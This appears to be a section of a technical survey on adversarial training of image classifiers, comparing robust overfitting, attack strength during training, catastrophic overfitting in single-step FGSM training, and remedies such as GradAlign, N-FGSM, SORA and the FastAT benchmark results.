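Varying the amount of training data can distinguish the stability explanation from the memorisation explanation. One test is to double the number of images while keeping the number of steps and the learning rates the same. If sensitivity to the attack is the main cause of the gap, the gap should hardly change. If memorisation is the main cause, the gap should shrink, because the model has more images to memorise and trains on each one half as often. Extra data is known to help, which favours memorisation, but most comparisons also change the training length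 or the source of the images.

Curvature and memorisation are harder to separate because both increase after a learning-rate cut. One could test their effects by continuing two runs from the same checkpoint, penalising curvature in only one, and comparing the networks at equal robust training accuracy. If the penalised network were more robust, that would show that curvature matters beyond how closely the network fits its training data. Weight perturbation, which favours flatter regions of the loss, is close to this test, but Xu and Zhang found that it also left the training loss higher.

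The explanations conflict most directly over whether hard images or low-loss images cause the decline. Tian and Mao point out a similar conflict between two earlier explanations. The findings may be compatible, because a loss threshold applied throughout training also removes a hard image once the network starts to fit it. One could test this by ranking the images in a separate run, then permanently removing either the hardest fifth or the easiest fifth at epoch 100. Removing the hardest fifth should prevent more of the decline than removing the easiest fifth under Liu and colleagues' account, and less under Yu and colleagues'.

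A small change to Tian and Mao's experiment would test whether the attacked images become harder to learn. The original network could train on half of the training set, and the new network on attacked images from the other half. If the new network's test error still rose from about 4% to 24%, the changing attacks would be a problem even without memorisation. If the error stayed low, the increase in the original experiment would come from the original network's memorisation of its training images.

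## Attack strength during training

The strength of a training attack depends on the radius ε, which limits the size of the perturbation, and on how thoroughly the attack searches within that radius. The number of steps K, the step size α and the number of random restarts control the search. A larger radius makes the training problem harder but adds no passes, since PGD-10 takes ten steps at any radius. A more thorough search comes closer to finding the worst-case perturbation within the same radius, but each extra step adds one pass per batch.

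### The effect of the radius

An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can make every change allowed at 4/255, plus larger ones, so any one network's robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the radius grows. The best robust training accuracy an architecture can reach also falls, but robust test accuracy usually falls faster.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports the gap at both ends of the usual range of training radii. Ordinary training, where the radius is zero, left a gap of 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on SVHN. PGD training at a radius of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) left a gap in robust accuracy of 49.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.7 on SVHN. In their work on stability, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at radii between 0 and 8/255. The gap grew with the radius and was already large at 2/255.

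Robust overfitting also gets worse as the radius ε grows, but only up to a point. Xiao and colleagues scaled the step size with the radius on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so overly short steps don't explain the faster declines they found at larger radii. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, tested a wider range, from no attack to PGD-25 at 20/255. The decline in robust test accuracy grew up to a radius of around 10/255 and then shrank. They changed K and ε together, so their curve alone can't separate the two effects.

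Wei and colleagues attribute the reversal to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. On their account, the network learns these features early and drops them late in training, because they also raise the score of the wrong class. At very large radii, it learns fewer of them and so drops fewer later. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, their index of shared features fell from 25.6 to 9.0 at a radius of 8/255, and from 17.5 to 8.4 at 16/255.

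The smaller raw decline in robust accuracy at 16/255 may partly reflect its much lower peak. As a share of the peak, robust accuracy fell by 11% at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255.

A network meant to withstand attacks of radius 8/255 can be trained at a different radius. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) compares networks trained at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, all tested at 8/255, and reports better robustness at larger training radii. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports only a small gain from a slightly larger radius. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.65% after training at 8.8/255 and 51.81% after training at 9.6/255. Much larger radii can greatly reduce clean accuracy, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with stronger attacks on low-loss images.

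### Why large radii are hard to train on

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the radius affects optimisation. Their simplest example has one input, x = 1, one weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. With an attacker, the loss becomes

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\big)$$

Without an attacker, the slope at θ = 0 is 0.5. With an attacker, the slope just below θ = 0 is (1 − ε)/2. For ε = 0.6 that is 0.2, so gradient descent leaves the starting region at 40% of the normal speed. For ε = 1.2 the slope is −0.1, which pushes θ back to zero, where the model gives both classes a probability of one half for every input.

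Liu and colleagues proved that in linear models with many classes, setting all the weights to zero also minimises the loss above some radius. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but these usually start with weights close to zero, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. During its first 2,000 updates, a larger radius led to smaller gradients, slower movement away from the starting weights and a slower fall in robust training error. Narrow networks can fail completely if every unit in one layer outputs zero for all training images, because no gradient then reaches the layers before it.

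Late in training, the gradients are too large instead. In the one-weight example, the slope jumps by ε at θ = 0, which is the same loss of smoothness that the stability account relies on. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were almost zero in ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training. They were larger at larger radii, so the weights kept bouncing around. The largest curvatures of the loss also grew with the radius.

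To connect the curvature with the attack, Liu and colleagues moved the weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the resulting attacks. The attacks differed greatly when the weights moved along the most curved direction, but hardly at all when they moved along a random one.

Their theorem about gradients late in training is weaker evidence than these experiments. If L′ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes with the input, the theorem shows that the long-run probability of a gradient longer than γεL′ is at most 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), which is one third for γ = 4. This allows large gradients but doesn't prove that they occur. All of these difficulties concern the loss on the training set, so they better explain why large radii are hard to fit than why there is a robust generalisation gap.

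### Radius warm-up

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to start with a small radius and increase it. At epoch d of a period of D epochs, their two schedules set the radius to

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

and clip the result to lie between zero and the target radius. On CIFAR-10 they used ε_min = 0, ε_max = 16/255 and a target of 8/255, so both schedules reach the target halfway through the period. The attack takes ten steps throughout, with a step size of ε/4, so warm-up adds no passes.

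They also tried a periodic version, which resets the learning rate and the radius after epochs 100 and 150 and combines the predictions of three networks, one saved at the end of each period. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the lower of the accuracies under two versions of Auto-PGD that use different loss functions.

| Network | Radius schedule | Clean, one network | Robust, one network | Robust, three networks |
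|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Constant | 71.8% | 41.4% | 43.4% |
| VGG | Cosine | 74.9% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| VGG | Linear | 76.4% | 41.6% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Constant | 81.4% | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Cosine | 81.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 81.5% | 44.3% | 49.3% |

Warm-up alone raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points. On VGG, an older architecture without shortcut connections, it barely changed robustness but raised clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Combining three networks helped the ResNet-18 much more, adding 6.3 points even at a constant radius. That version needs no extra compute for training, but it triples the compute needed to classify an image.

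The single networks were also taken after 200 epochs, when robust overfitting has normally lowered robust accuracy by several points. Warming up the radius may have helped partly by delaying this overfitting, in which case early stopping at a constant radius could give a similar gain. The benefit for optimisation is clearer on MNIST at the large radius of 0.4, where warming up the radius let training succeed over a wider range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have this effect.

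### The effect of a better search

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) compares two training attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. One takes seven steps of 2/255 and needs eight passes per batch, while the other takes two steps of 8/255 and needs three.

| Test | Seven small steps in training | Two large steps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| PGD-7 | 51.2% | 50.5% |
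| PGD-20 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| PGD-100 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Training with the attack that needed less compute lowered robust accuracy by about one point. That attack could still move a pixel value across the full permitted range, because two steps of 8/255 cover the range's width of 16/255.

Training with few attack steps can also leave a model much less robust. *TAET* (2025), a study of training sets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, reports 19.8% accuracy under AutoAttack after training with five steps and 31.2% with ten. Clean accuracy fell from 78.9% with five steps to 74.3% with ten. An epoch took 54 seconds with five steps, 85 with ten, 208 with thirty and 270 with forty, or about 6 seconds per extra step. Accuracy under FGSM peaked at thirty steps, but the study recommends ten as a compromise.

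On ImageNet, the effect of K, the number of attack steps used in training, depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) tests its networks with 2,000 PGD steps. Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 20 changed accuracy on this test by between −7.3 and +0.5 points. With five steps, two recipes gave almost no robustness, while others lost only a little of it.

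These comparisons measure robustness only on test images, so they don't show how K affects the gap. If the search is already nearly complete, a larger K barely changes the attacked images, so neither accuracy should change much. If the search is poor, a larger K should raise robust training accuracy under a strong attack, because the network trains on changes closer to those the attack produces. Robust test accuracy should rise too, but possibly by less, so the gap could widen. Measuring this would require varying only K at a fixed radius, then attacking the training and test images in the same way.

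### Why extra steps help less and less

PGD with a fixed step size soon makes little further progress. At a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, eight steps can take a pixel value from one edge of the permitted range to the other. After that, many values stay at an edge, and others jump back and forth across the best point because the step is too long to land on it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) builds on this tendency to cycle and reports that, on ImageNet, ordinary PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by RobustBench's set of attacks, which needs much more computation.

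Adding attack steps at test time has quickly diminishing returns. For the network trained with seven small steps, going from 7 to 20 test steps lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and the next 80 steps lowered it by only 0.4. A better choice of step size can still strengthen the attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and Auto-PGD still reached a higher loss for every number of steps they tried.

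Strengthening an attack also has less effect on the training update once the attack succeeds. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's output score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. If extra attack steps reduce p from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but 1 − p rises only from 0.90 to 0.99.

Restarts matter more for testing than for training. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 100 steps lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 random restarts added, accuracy on a subset of 1,000 images was 52.9%. Those restarts multiply the attack's computation by 1,000, and training with a random start already gives each image a new starting point every epoch.

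### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training shortens the search on images where the attack has already succeeded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full-strength attacks push some images far into the territory of another class. Fitting them there can spoil the network's answers on clean images. They look instead for the mildest change that still fools the network with some confidence:

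$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\min_{y'}\ell(f(x+\delta),y')\ge\rho$$

Here ρ is a margin that ensures the network clearly prefers a wrong class. In practice, they approximate this with a version of PGD that can stop early:

1. Start from the clean image and check the network's prediction.
2. While the prediction is correct, take ordinary PGD steps, up to K in total.
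3. Once the prediction is wrong, take at most τ more steps within the same total, then stop.

With τ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and with τ = K it is ordinary PGD. In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, running all 20 attack steps mixed up the two classes' outputs in a late layer of a small network, and stopping at the first error largely prevented this. But the network had first trained on clean images only, so a few steps were probably enough to fool it and 20 were far too many.

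The amount of compute saved depends on how often the attack succeeds. Suppose K is 10, τ is 0, and 40% of the attacks succeed after three steps while the rest run to the end. The attacks then average 7.2 steps, and the total falls from 11 passes to 8.2. Once the network withstands 95% of the attacks on its training images, nearly every attack runs for all ten steps, so the saving is at most about 5%.

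The method also uses milder attacks on images that are hard for the network. Liu and colleagues argue that successful remedies for robust overfitting adapt either the inputs, as this method does, or the labels, so that the network does not fit hard images at full strength.

Zhang and colleagues mainly claim better clean accuracy at a similar level of robustness. RobustBench lists their WideResNet-34-10 at 84.5% clean accuracy and 53.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same architecture. The two networks are similarly robust, since the difference under AutoAttack is smaller than the sampling error on 10,000 images, but Zhang and colleagues' network has no advantage in clean accuracy. The networks may also differ in other training settings, so this is not a controlled test of the stopping rule.

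### Testing both sets with the same strong attack

A weaker training attack can shrink the gap simply because the network fits its training set less well. If the attack searches poorly for adversarial examples, it can also leave the network robust only to similarly weak attacks. Measuring the gap with the same attack then overstates robust accuracy on both the training and test sets, so the difference between them means little.

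To tell these cases apart, choose one attack that is stronger than any used in training, such as AutoAttack at 8/255. Run it on the test images and on an equal number of training images, for every network in the comparison, and look at both accuracies:

- If the gap is smaller and test accuracy is higher, the network generalises better.
- If the gap is smaller but test accuracy is no higher, the network only fits the training set less well.
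- If both accuracies are far below those under the training attack, the network is robust mainly to weak attacks.

The dropout experiments in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* show how to read such results. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. The test attack targets each wrong class in turn. Each training accuracy below is the published test accuracy plus the published gap.

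| Dataset and method | Dropout | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | No | 92.1% | 42.1% | 49.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | Yes | 85.4% | 41.3% | 44.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | No | 88.7% | 46.1% | 42.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | Yes | 76.2% | 49.7% | 26.5 points |

Dropout narrowed the gap in both cases. With PGD training, the whole reduction came from a poorer fit to the training set, and test accuracy fell slightly. With TRADES, test accuracy rose by 3.7 points, so the network generalised better.

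Adding steps to the test attack can reveal that a network is robust only to weak attacks. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on large output scores instead of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 49.7% under 20 PGD steps, 42.4% under 100 and 40.9% under 1,000.

However, more steps of the same kind may not be enough. Song, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization*, train on points sampled around the path of a PGD attack, with softer labels for points further from the clean image. They report a smaller gap than other methods when measured with PGD. They also report a robust test accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under the same ten-step attack they used in training, 23 points above ordinary PGD training. Most of that lead remained when the attack ran for 100 steps.

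Those results don't settle whether the gap really shrank. The adversarial interpolation network also looked strong under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy by about half. Song and colleagues tested with other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and their network stayed well ahead on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, its lead over PGD training fell from 12.7 points under PGD to 3.5 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss. Because the lead depends so much on the attack's loss function, a test with AutoAttack on both the training and test images is needed.

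## Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single-step attack saves the most computation, since FGSM needs two passes per batch and PGD-7 needs eight. Researchers long dismissed this approach because models trained with plain FGSM often failed against PGD. Since 2020, work on "fast adversarial training" has brought single-step methods close to multi-step ones on small images, but some runs still fail suddenly.

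### The 2020 recipe

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work on CIFAR-10 by changing how it builds each attack:

1. Start from a random change, with each value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move every value by 1.25ε (10/255 at the usual radius) in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result to the range from −ε to ε.

Plain FGSM moves every value to the edge of the permitted range. After a random start, a step of ε moves only half of them to the edge, a step of 1.25ε moves 62.5%, and a step of 2ε moves all of them.

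The table gives test accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 after 30 epochs at a radius of 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Training failed completely in the two cases where every value ended at the edge.

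Wong and colleagues combined this attack with a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic, which let them train for far fewer epochs. FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 17.5 minutes for PGD-7 with the same improvements. FGSM needs a quarter as many passes per epoch as PGD-7, but it ran for 15 epochs instead of 10, so the total fell by a factor of 2.7, from 80 passes per image to 30. On ImageNet, 15 epochs took 12 hours on four cards and gave 43.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255.

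"Fast is better than free" (Wong et al., 2020) concludes that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its MNIST results support this. For small networks, an exact calculation of robustness at a radius of 0.1 gave 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so a weak test did not inflate the figures. The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable. With the same network and training improvements, a longer PGD-7 run reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, 4.6 points above the best FGSM result, which took 12 minutes.

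### How the collapse happens

The failures in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training works only while the loss stays nearly linear around each image. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how this breaks down:

1. Early in training the loss is close to linear, and accuracies under FGSM and PGD are similar.
2. A few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to bend around the clean image and the point where FGSM lands. The loss rises between the two points, but the network still classifies everything there correctly.
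3. The bump grows until the network misclassifies images inside it. PGD finds these images, while FGSM steps over them.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 at the clean image, 2.5 at a change of 3/255 and 0.1 at 8/255 (invented figures). FGSM takes a single step to 8/255 and returns an image with lower loss than the original. PGD, with steps of 2/255, can stop near the peak. Training on the FGSM image does nothing to flatten the peak, because the loss at 8/255 is already low.

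*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) uses the term "abnormal adversarial examples" for images whose loss falls after they are attacked. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them and worsens the overfitting.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to withstand changes of particular sizes, a failure they call epsilon overfitting. Wong and colleagues saw a related sign when they ran PGD on a collapsed network. More of the changes it found lay between zero and the edge of the permitted range, where plain FGSM produces none.

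Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In one run, robust accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and most of the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The network tended to fail first on images it had classified by a narrow margin.

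The usual training measurements give little sign of catastrophic overfitting. Over 100 batches spanning the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy under PGD with three steps rose to 86%, so a weak multi-step test would have shown an improvement. The clearest warning was a fall in the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. This similarity is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated.

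### How it differs from robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting takes a fraction of an epoch and occurs because the training attack stops finding harmful changes to the input, whereas robust overfitting develops over dozens of epochs and can occur even with strong training attacks.

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting differ most clearly in robust accuracy on the training images. Under PGD, this accuracy keeps rising during robust overfitting, but Wong and colleagues found that it drops to 0% during catastrophic overfitting, along with robust test accuracy. The robust generalisation gap is then zero, even though the network cannot withstand a PGD attack.

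The choice of attack can hide this completely. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start and a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one. The final network classified 80.8% of clean test images correctly, 76.6% after FGSM and none after PGD-10. On the training images, its accuracy after FGSM was at least as high as on clean ones. Comparing FGSM accuracy on the training images with PGD accuracy on the test images would therefore show a very large gap, nearly all of it due to the change of attack.

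Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising certain training patterns too strongly. This view may help in designing remedies for all three, but a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting has not memorised how to resist PGD, even on its training images.

The collapse also affects training images, so running a few PGD steps on one training batch per epoch is often enough to detect it. Wong and colleagues used this check to stop training early, and the run whose attacks started at the clean image reached 38.9% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had stopped so soon.

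### GradAlign, N-FGSM and abnormal examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced GradAlign in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). It adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the loss surface nearly linear within the attack radius:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is a random change within the radius and λ sets the penalty's weight. If the loss is exactly linear, the two gradients point the same way, so their cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. GradAlign prevented collapse at radii too large for FGSM training alone and brought robustness closer to that of PGD-10 training.

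GradAlign is slow because its penalty is computed from gradients, which must be differentiated again to update the weights. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 run took 3.0 hours with GradAlign, 2.3 with PGD-10 and 0.9 with FGSM and a random start. GradAlign can also fail. All three GradAlign runs collapsed in Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255, perhaps because the schedule or penalty weight differed from the original.

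N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), prevents many collapses without adding any passes. It draws the starting noise from a wider range, typically −2ε to 2ε, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result. The final change to a pixel value, measured in the direction of the gradient's sign, can therefore lie between −ε and 3ε, with an average of ε. The network trains on changes of many sizes, including some larger than the radius used in testing. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the effect as implicit regularisation, since the noise smooths the loss without an explicit penalty.

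Lin's method, AAER, penalises the network for producing abnormal examples, which are images whose loss is lower after the attack than before. It adds almost no training time because it mostly uses quantities that training already computes. AAER responds to a symptom that appears as the collapse begins, whereas GradAlign and N-FGSM try to keep the loss smooth throughout training.

### Weight drift and backdoors

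Two accounts from 2026 try to explain catastrophic overfitting by what happens inside the network. Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss but destroys robustness. To test this, Pan compared the current weights with their exponential moving average, a running average in which recent values count most. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

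The 7.5% change in loss is larger than it sounds. The training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label over all ten classes. Under the usual definition of smoothing, even perfect predictions then have a loss of 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of that range.

The account also does not explain what starts the drift. Pan's theory treats the drift as random, so averaging would cancel it out. But Pan concedes that in plain FGSM training, where these measurements come from, the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too. That direction could arise because a bent loss surface lowers the FGSM training loss.

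Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. The method also penalises the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of the runs that used it, which averaged 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

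However, the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs. Another run had collapsed when the reset was disabled but did not collapse when it was enabled, even though it was never triggered, so chance must have played a part. The best evidence comes from repeating a single run with different thresholds. With a threshold of eight points, the run ended at 50.6% robust accuracy. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.9%. Resets cannot fix plain FGSM training, because its average drifts too.

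Zhao and colleagues compare collapsed networks to backdoored ones, which have a hidden association between a small trigger pattern and a class. They argue that FGSM changes come to contain patterns shared by images of the same class, and that the network learns to predict the label from these patterns through a separate internal pathway. It then classifies FGSM images correctly without becoming robust to other changes.

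They tested the idea by penalising changes that resembled the average change for their class. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start no longer collapsed and ended at 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10. They also found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights. Penalising these weights kept all three runs stable and gave 36.2% accuracy under PGD-10, whereas an ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the weights did not prevent the collapse.

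The penalties prevented collapse in these experiments, but many unrelated penalties also prevent it, so this does not prove that triggers are the cause. Pan's findings suggest that the damage is more widespread. Restoring the fifth of weight tensors that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. The two tests are not equivalent, since Zhao and colleagues penalised individual weights and Pan restored whole tensors.

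### SORA and the quadratic upper bound

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, adjusts the length of the attack step to the shape of the loss. It compares the gradient g at the random starting point with the gradient g′ at the attacked image. Training already computes g to build the attack, and obtains g′ by extending the computation for the weight update back to the image. From these it calculates

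$$v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. In practice v is a running average over batches, and α* is 2ε whenever v is 1 or more. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, v is 1 and the step takes its maximum length. If the gradient changes a lot along the way, v falls and the step shortens. At ε = 8/255, α* is about 5/255 for v = 0 and 10/255 for v = 0.5, and reaches the maximum of 16/255 once v exceeds 0.68. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*.

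On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost the whole run. Starting from noise between −ε and ε, it then changed inputs by between −ε and 3ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, the same range as N-FGSM. The adaptive step matters more on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and both N-FGSM and AAER reached 1.9%. Results were closer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.6%, N-FGSM 15.5% and AAER 17.2%.

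Teymourian and colleagues ran each method with the same settings on every dataset, which favours methods that need little tuning. They also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that did well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on the other datasets.

Their experiments give less support to the idea that varied step sizes prevent the collapse. On PathMNIST, removing the random choice of step for each pixel value lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive length lowered it to 17.2%.

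You and Lee change the training loss and leave the attack alone. They replace the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound on it. Let z be the network's output scores on the clean image and Δ the change in those scores under attack. Then

$$\ell(z+\Delta,y)\;\le\;\ell(z,y)+\Delta\cdot\nabla_z\ell(z,y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

The bound holds because the curvature of cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores never exceeds ½. The first term on the right rewards accuracy on clean images, the second penalises score changes that raise the loss, and the third penalises any change in the scores. For two classes with scores of 2 and 0, the first of which is correct, the clean loss is 0.13. If an attack swaps the scores, the true loss is 2.13 and the bound is 0.13 + 0.48 + 2 = 2.60.

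The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training time in brackets. FGSM-PGI is a single-step method that starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs.

| Training method | Usual loss | Upper bound throughout |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.3% (0.86 h) | 38.5% (1.16 h) |
| N-FGSM | 45.2% (0.58 h) | 47.0% (0.70 h) |
| GradAlign | 45.8% (3.02 h) | 47.3% (3.27 h) |
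| FGSM-PGI | 48.4% (0.89 h) | 48.4% (1.19 h) |
| PGD-10 | 48.3% (2.34 h) | 49.9% (2.64 h) |

The bound helped N-FGSM and GradAlign but made no difference to FGSM-PGI, the strongest single-step method in the table. It made FGSM with a random start clearly worse, which You and Lee attribute to the poor quality of FGSM's attacks. PGD-10 gained as much as GradAlign, so the bound improves the loss generally rather than compensating specifically for the use of a single step.

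### The FastAT Benchmark

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 methods in one codebase to compare single-step methods under common settings. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, label smoothing and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images and averaged results over three runs.

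The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The Tiny-ImageNet results, on a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, are for a PreAct ResNet-18. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked batches, and LIET is meant to remove label information from the attack. FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty that makes training converge more smoothly.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
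|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 min | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 116 min | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 min | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 min | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 44 min | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 30 min | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 min | 24.9% | 18.8% |
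| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 min | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 33 min | 16.6% | 14.9% |

LIET and FGSM-PGI come within about half a point of the best multi-step result on all three datasets, in well under half the time. NuAT does so only on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD training and was less robust, and FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of memory, about four times as much as LIET. Pan's method with resets, tested later under the same rules, reached 50.5%, 27.2% and 20.5% on the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it took about half as long as PGD training.

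Pan and Yao also say that single-step methods can surpass PGD training, but this mostly reflects comparisons with PGD training run without weight averaging. They applied averaging to the single-step methods, so the fair comparison is with averaged PGD training. The result also depends on the test attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET is 1.8 points ahead of averaged PGD training under PGD-20 but half a point behind under AutoAttack. Pan co-developed LIET, although the shared code and settings leave less room to favour it.

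Some collapses do not show in the figures, because choosing the best checkpoint can recover a network from before the failure. This is why plain FGSM scores 37.3%. But this does not always work. ELLE, another method that encourages a linear loss, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Three runs with those statistics could be two near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, ELLE averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the failure was largely undetectable with that attack.

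### Robust accuracy on training images

None of the single-step studies discussed here reports robust accuracy on both training and test images, under the same strong attack, for a network that has not collapsed. Pan and Yao report it only on test images, as do You and Lee, and Teymourian and colleagues, in their main results. Wong and colleagues' measurements on training data show the collapse to zero, and Zhao and colleagues' show high accuracy under FGSM. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) compares training and test loss after FGSM training and finds a smaller difference in more robust networks, but the loss appears to be measured on clean images.

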